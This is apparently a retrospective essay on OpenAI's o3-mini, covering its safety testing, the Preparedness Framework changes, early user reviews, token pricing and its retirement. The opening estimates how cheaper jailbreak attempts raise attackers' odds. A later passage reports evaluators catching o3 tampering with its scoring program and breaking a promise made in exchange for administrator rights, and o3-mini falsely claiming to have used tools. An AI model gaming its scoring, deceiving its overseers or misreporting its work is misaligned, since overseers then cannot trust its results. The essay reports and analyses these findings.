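The arena results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. o3-mini costs 93% less than o1, so an attacker could make about 14 attempts on it for the price of one on o1. If each attempt succeeded independently at o3-mini's average rate in the arena, at least one of the 14 would succeed about 40% of the time, compared with 1.9% for one attempt on o1. The real difference would be smaller, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, and OpenAI can ban accounts.

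The argument is most convincing for misuse that depends on volume, such as fraud or propaganda. It applies much less to biological weapons, because someone who lacks laboratory skills gains little from cheaper conversations with a model.

OpenAI used the same reasoning in the Deep Research card, where it argued that the agent was too slow and costly to run for mass persuasion, and that a propagandist would probably prefer a cheaper and faster model. o3-mini fits that description. Cost is also a factor in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as revised in April. One condition for tracking a risk is that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or for that cost without advanced AI.

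### Testing the agent as well as the model

Mowshowitz's other main argument was that OpenAI should test the agents people build on a model, because an agent can do things that the model alone can't. He saw no sign that OpenAI had run its risk tests on Deep Research, and wrote as if o3-mini might be the model inside it. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3 and used o3-mini only to summarize that model's chain of thought. This made his concern more pressing, because the public was using an agent that had a stronger model and no published risk rating.

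OpenAI published the Deep Research system card on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. OpenAI rated the agent Medium in all four risk categories, including its first Medium for cybersecurity. Without web access, Deep Research solved 47% of the professional hacking exercises, compared with 21% for o3-mini. Deep Research also beat o1 by 30 points on the internal code changes where o3-mini had scored 0%.

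OpenAI said it had run safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the first launch, and then more tests on selected risks before it extended access beyond Pro subscribers. If so, Mowshowitz was wrong to suspect OpenAI had skipped the tests. But outsiders had to wait more than three weeks for the results, and the card doesn't show which results OpenAI already had on 2 February.

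The results only partly support the idea that an agent is riskier than the model inside it. With web access, Deep Research solved 70% of the professional hacking exercises, but it had often found hints or published solutions online. When OpenAI removed those attempts, web access made no significant difference. The agent also scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified with or without web access. Most of the improvement over o3-mini therefore probably came from the stronger model. Still, OpenAI could learn this only by testing the agent, and the scaffold had made a large difference to o3-mini's SWE-bench score. The April framework explicitly covers any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, which is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for.

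### Did o3 stay at Medium?

Mowshowitz wrote that if the full o3 improved on o3-mini as much as o1 had on o1-mini, it was "not obviously going to stay at Medium risk", though he thought it would probably turn out fine. The Deep Research card gave him some reason for concern, because OpenAI warned there that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would mean a High rating.

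OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and its Safety Advisory Group found that the model didn't reach High in any category. But OpenAI had revised the framework the day before:

- It dropped the Low and Medium ratings, which it said had played no practical role, and kept only High and Critical.
- It removed persuasion, which didn't fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). Its usage policies would cover that risk instead.
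- It split up model autonomy. AI self-improvement became a category with its own thresholds, while long-range autonomy and self-replication became subjects for further research.
- It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list, partly because it couldn't study them properly without classified information.

OpenAI therefore never rated the released o3 on the scale Mowshowitz had in mind. The closest evidence is the rating of Deep Research, which ran on an early o3 and got Medium in every category. His guess that o3 would be fine was probably right under the old rules too, but OpenAI published no persuasion rating for the released model.

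Mowshowitz also predicted that o3 would "raise questions", and it did, though mostly about its behaviour. OpenAI reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts, for example by tampering with the program that scored it. In a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, o3 promised, in exchange for administrator rights, not to use a certain tool and then used it. Neither group thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe. The revised framework has no High threshold for this kind of behaviour and lists undermining safeguards, including by deception, as a research subject.

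## How did users and Mowshowitz rate o3-mini?

Early users mostly liked o3-mini, especially for its speed and price. Mowshowitz considered it a faster and cheaper o1 and recommended its high setting for some tasks, but he preferred other models for most. Parts of his advice were out of date within days, and OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT after 75 days.

### What the first users tried

The most useful report in Mowshowitz's review came from McKay Wrigley, a programmer who ran eight to ten agents that he said needed o1 to work. Wrigley switched two of them to o3-mini, and both still worked, much faster and much more cheaply. Because he tested software that already did a job, his report tells a developer more than a demonstration does. But two agents are a small sample. If o3-mini could run only five of ten such agents, two picked at random would both work 22% of the time.

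Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, offered o3-mini to all its users, but its own developers still preferred Claude Sonnet for most tasks. Their preference deserves some weight because they work with these models all day and can choose any of them. Mowshowitz thought o3-mini might be worth using when Sonnet's tendency to claim it could do everything became a problem.

Other users asked for small programs. o3-mini-high wrote a version of the arcade game Breakout in one attempt. That is impressive, although the model had probably seen many of the online copies of Breakout in training. Another test was to write a Python program that shows a ball bouncing inside a spinning hexagon, with gravity and friction. o3-mini did better than R1, but Mowshowitz couldn't tell by how much because the answers seemed unreliable. The successes fit the WeirdML results, in which o3-mini's programs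 rarely failed to run.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, asked o3-mini-high with web search for a short brief on a topic he knew well enough to notice mistakes. He rated it at least as good as the brief from Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, and it took about a tenth of the time. He described only one brief from o3-mini-high.

Reports on mathematics were mixed. Asked to define a dinatural transformation, a concept from category theory, o3-mini wrote an equation but avoided the hexagon-shaped diagram that usually goes with it. Another user asked Matteo Capucci for a verdict, and he gave the model a point for knowing its limits. The mathematician Daniel Litt, cited in Mowshowitz's roundup that week, got wrong answers from o3-mini-high to a number of questions but found them far more useful than earlier models' wrong answers.

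Two users were less impressed. Jeffrey Soreff, who has his own set of test questions, saw little difference between o3-mini and o3-mini-high, although OpenAI's AIME scores for the two differ by about ten points. Nabeel Qureshi still preferred Claude for conversation and called it his one true friend among language models. OpenAI hadn't built o3-mini for conversation, so his preference is weak evidence of how well the model did its intended work.

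### Mowshowitz's verdict and advice

Mowshowitz describes o3-mini as mostly a faster, cheaper o1, which fits its mathematics and coding scores but overstates its general knowledge. The only speed figure he gives is that o3-mini took about 7.5 seconds to produce its first word, roughly a quarter less than o1-mini. His evidence that it was faster than o1 came from users such as Wrigley.

He ended the post with advice on which model to use. Anyone who cared a lot about an answer, he wrote, should ask at least three models. For a single query, he recommended the following:

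| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding, conversation, light brainstorming and reading papers | Claude Sonnet |
| A complex program in one attempt, or a tricky bug | o3-mini-high or o1-pro |
| The hardest reasoning, without web access | o1-pro, for Pro subscribers |
| Hard reasoning with web access, or without a Pro plan | o3-mini-high |
| Reasoning about attached files | o1-pro if available, otherwise o1 or R1 |
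| Reasoning about very long texts | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Questions that need a lot of online research | Deep Research |

o3-mini at its default setting isn't on the list. Mowshowitz recommended only o3-mini-high, which free users couldn't choose and Plus subscribers could use only up to a weekly limit. Someone who had reached that limit would not have learned from the list whether ordinary o3-mini was the next best choice.

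The coding advice was mostly secondhand, and Mowshowitz introduced it as what "a lot of people are saying". But in a list that Mowshowitz published a few days later, a developer known as Sully said he also used Sonnet for most coding and chat, and o1-pro for difficult changes across many files. Sully thought much more highly of ordinary o3-mini. He gave it ten out of ten for structured outputs, said that most of his agents finally worked with it, and saw no reason to keep using GPT-4o. His only complaint was o3-mini's "terrible design taste" when it built user interfaces.

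The two lists differ because Mowshowitz was advising people who type questions into a chat window, while Sully was calling models from his own software. For Sully, price, speed and a dependable output format mattered more than a slightly better answer. Wrigley's report is consistent with this, and o3-mini was probably a bigger improvement for developers than for paying ChatGPT subscribers.

Some users rated o1-pro, Mowshowitz's first choice for hard reasoning, even more highly than he did. The economist Tyler Cowen called it the smartest publicly released "knowledge entity" apart from Deep Research and said he struggled to find economics questions it couldn't answer. Mowshowitz agreed that it suited Cowen's questions but found reasoning models much less suited to his own.

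### R1's place in the advice

Mowshowitz's reasons to try R1 were that it was free, its visible reasoning was informative, it wrote well, and it had almost no safety restrictions. But he almost never wanted to use it alone, and described it as "part of the team now". A few days later, he recalled using R1 a lot in an earlier week. By then he was using o3-mini-high for his reasoning tasks, along with Google's free Flash Thinking.

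His view of R1's writing fits the Qwen team's creative writing results. He credited R1's writing to better fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds. A reader objected that R1 wrote better because it had received less of the training on human preferences that tends to make a model's prose bland. The reader pointed out that o1-mini and o3-mini wrote worse than the older GPT-4. Neither offered a test to settle the question.

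### What o3-mini cost

Developers pay for a model by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. On release day, Willison had o3-mini summarize a long online discussion about itself. The model read 18,936 tokens and produced 2,905, including its hidden reasoning, which OpenAI charges for as output. At $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the cost was:

18,936 × $1.10/1,000,000 + 2,905 × $4.40/1,000,000 = $0.0336, or 3.36 cents.

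The table applies other models' prices to the same token counts. The R1 prices are the ones DeepSeek (2025) announced for its own service on 20 January.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 45.8 cents |
| o1-mini | $3.00 | $12.00 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | 7.6 cents |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 3.4 cents |
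| R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 1.7 cents |

In practice the token counts would differ, because some models produce more reasoning tokens than others. This hardly matters for o1, whose input alone would have cost 28 cents. R1 could have produced about 10,600 tokens, more than three times as many as o3-mini, for the same cost.

GPT-4o's cost is harder to compare with o3-mini's because GPT-4o doesn't write hidden reasoning. o3-mini was still cheaper on a task with a long input like Willison's. On a short question that GPT-4o could answer in 500 tokens, o3-mini would have cost more if it produced over about 1,140 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily do even on a simple problem.

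Whether R1 was cheaper than o3-mini also depended on who ran it. Sully wanted an American provider for R1 and couldn't find one with a decent price, so he considered o3-mini both better and cheaper. He said he would otherwise have moved a good part of his o3-mini work to R1.

ChatGPT subscribers didn't pay by the token at all, so for them the price difference mattered only through the message limits.

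### Other early reviewers

Willison was more cautious than most users in the roundup. He found the model hard to evaluate because it generally scored above GPT-4o and o1 but not on every test, and people now had to decide which of four OpenAI models suited each prompt. In *o3-mini is a mixed bag*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) similarly concluded on 5 February that the model was better than others at some things and worse at others.

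TechTalks' *What to know about OpenAI o3-mini* (2025) was more enthusiastic. Its reviewer asked for an interactive web page showing how several stock prices had grown, then for charts with harder calculations, such as the return on money invested on any given date. o3-mini got all of them right, but the reviewer was more impressed by its visible reasoning, which gave useful detail where earlier models had shown only vague headings. So OpenAI was already showing more of the reasoning at launch, before the larger change it made later in February.

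The Batch, in *Reasoning in High Gear*, reported that users praised the model's speed, reasoning and coding but found it poor at recalling facts. They got the best results from long prompts with plenty of context. The newsletter was too generous in concluding that o3-mini pushed AI towards being "a reliable professional partner rather than a smart intern", because in OpenAI's own tests the model had left out major parts of long tasks without flagging the omissions.

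The most careful early test came from the professional translator Tom Gally, whose comment Willison added to his post. Willison had thought o3-mini might suit translation because it could write up to 100,000 tokens at once, compared with 8,000 for R1. Gally gave both models a long Japanese speech to translate into English. At first glance R1's version seemed fine and o3-mini's read more smoothly. Then Gally compared the lengths:

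- His own polished translation had 11,021 characters.
- o3-mini's had 9,052, or 82% as many.
- R1's had 5,855, or 53% as many.

Near the end, R1 left out whole paragraphs and o3-mini switched to an odd shorthand, with slashes in place of "and". Gally had seen neither problem a month earlier, when he gave the same prompt and text to the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Output limits can't explain R1's omissions, because 5,855 characters of English come to fewer than 2,000 tokens. Gally tested only one speech. A reader without the Japanese original could easily have missed the faults he found.

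### What three days of posts could establish

The roundup shows that o3-mini-high could write Breakout in one attempt, since a single success proves that a model can do something. Users could also quickly tell that the model was fast and that it didn't accept PDFs. Several people with different jobs preferred Sonnet for everyday coding, and their agreement is better evidence than any one of their posts.

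The posts can't show how often o3-mini failed. People are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one, and they rarely mention how many attempts it took. They also knew which model they were using, and excitement about a new release can affect their judgement. Mowshowitz then chose which posts to include. Most came from programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the review has almost nothing from free users.

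Some faults also take longer than a weekend to find. In April, the research group Transluce reported that o3-mini, like o1 and o3, sometimes misrepresented what it could do. OpenAI's reasoning models claimed to have used a coding tool they didn't have more often than its GPT models did. Transluce found this by searching more than a thousand test conversations, most of them generated to study o3. Mowshowitz quoted the findings in his review of o3, but nobody in his February roundup had mentioned the problem.

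### How the advice aged

Mowshowitz's advice on attached files was out of date after nine days. On 12 February, OpenAI announced in a post that LatestLY reproduced that o1 and o3-mini now accepted files and images in ChatGPT. It also raised the o3-mini-high limit for Plus subscribers sevenfold, to 50 messages a day. Both changes made o3-mini-high a better choice than Mowshowitz's list suggested.

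OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. That day, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high replaced o1, o3-mini and o3-mini-high for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. Enterprise customers were to get the new models a week later. OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored higher than o3-mini at the same cost on AIME 2025, and that expert evaluators also preferred it for work outside science and mathematics.

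Once o3 was available, Mowshowitz saw little reason to choose a small model. He wrote that it had sometimes made sense to use o3-mini or o3-mini-high instead of o1 or o1-pro to save time, but o3 seemed fast enough to make this unnecessary. In February he had expected o3 to be a strict upgrade over o1. He planned to use o3 most of the time, mainly because it was so good with tools, but he found that it invented facts remarkably often. He also cited FrontierMath results in which o3 scored slightly below o3-mini-high and o4-mini scored almost twice as high as o3.

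Mowshowitz's general approach to coding stayed relevant longer than the specific models he named. In April he reported that people liked o3 for planning and finding bugs but used another model, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, to write the code. When he wrote *OpenAI Model Differentiation 101*, after o3-pro came out in June, he thought only GPT-4o, o3, o3-pro, GPT-4.5 and Deep Research mattered in ChatGPT.

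Developers kept o3-mini for much longer. The day after the April release, Willison (2025) quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that the company believed o4-mini was much better but didn't want to retire a model that developers still found useful. Some developers' prompts depended on the older model's quirks, and any replacement would make at least a few of them work worse.

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down o3-mini in the API. Its *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date, the same as for o1, o1-pro and o4-mini, and GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed o3-mini among the models awaiting shutdown, so it seems to have been retired on schedule, almost 21 months after its release. The full o3 is due to follow on 11 December 2026.

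Researchers can still repeat Gally's translation test or the hexagon test on R1, because anyone can keep a copy of its weights, but they can no longer do so on o3-mini through OpenAI's standard API.
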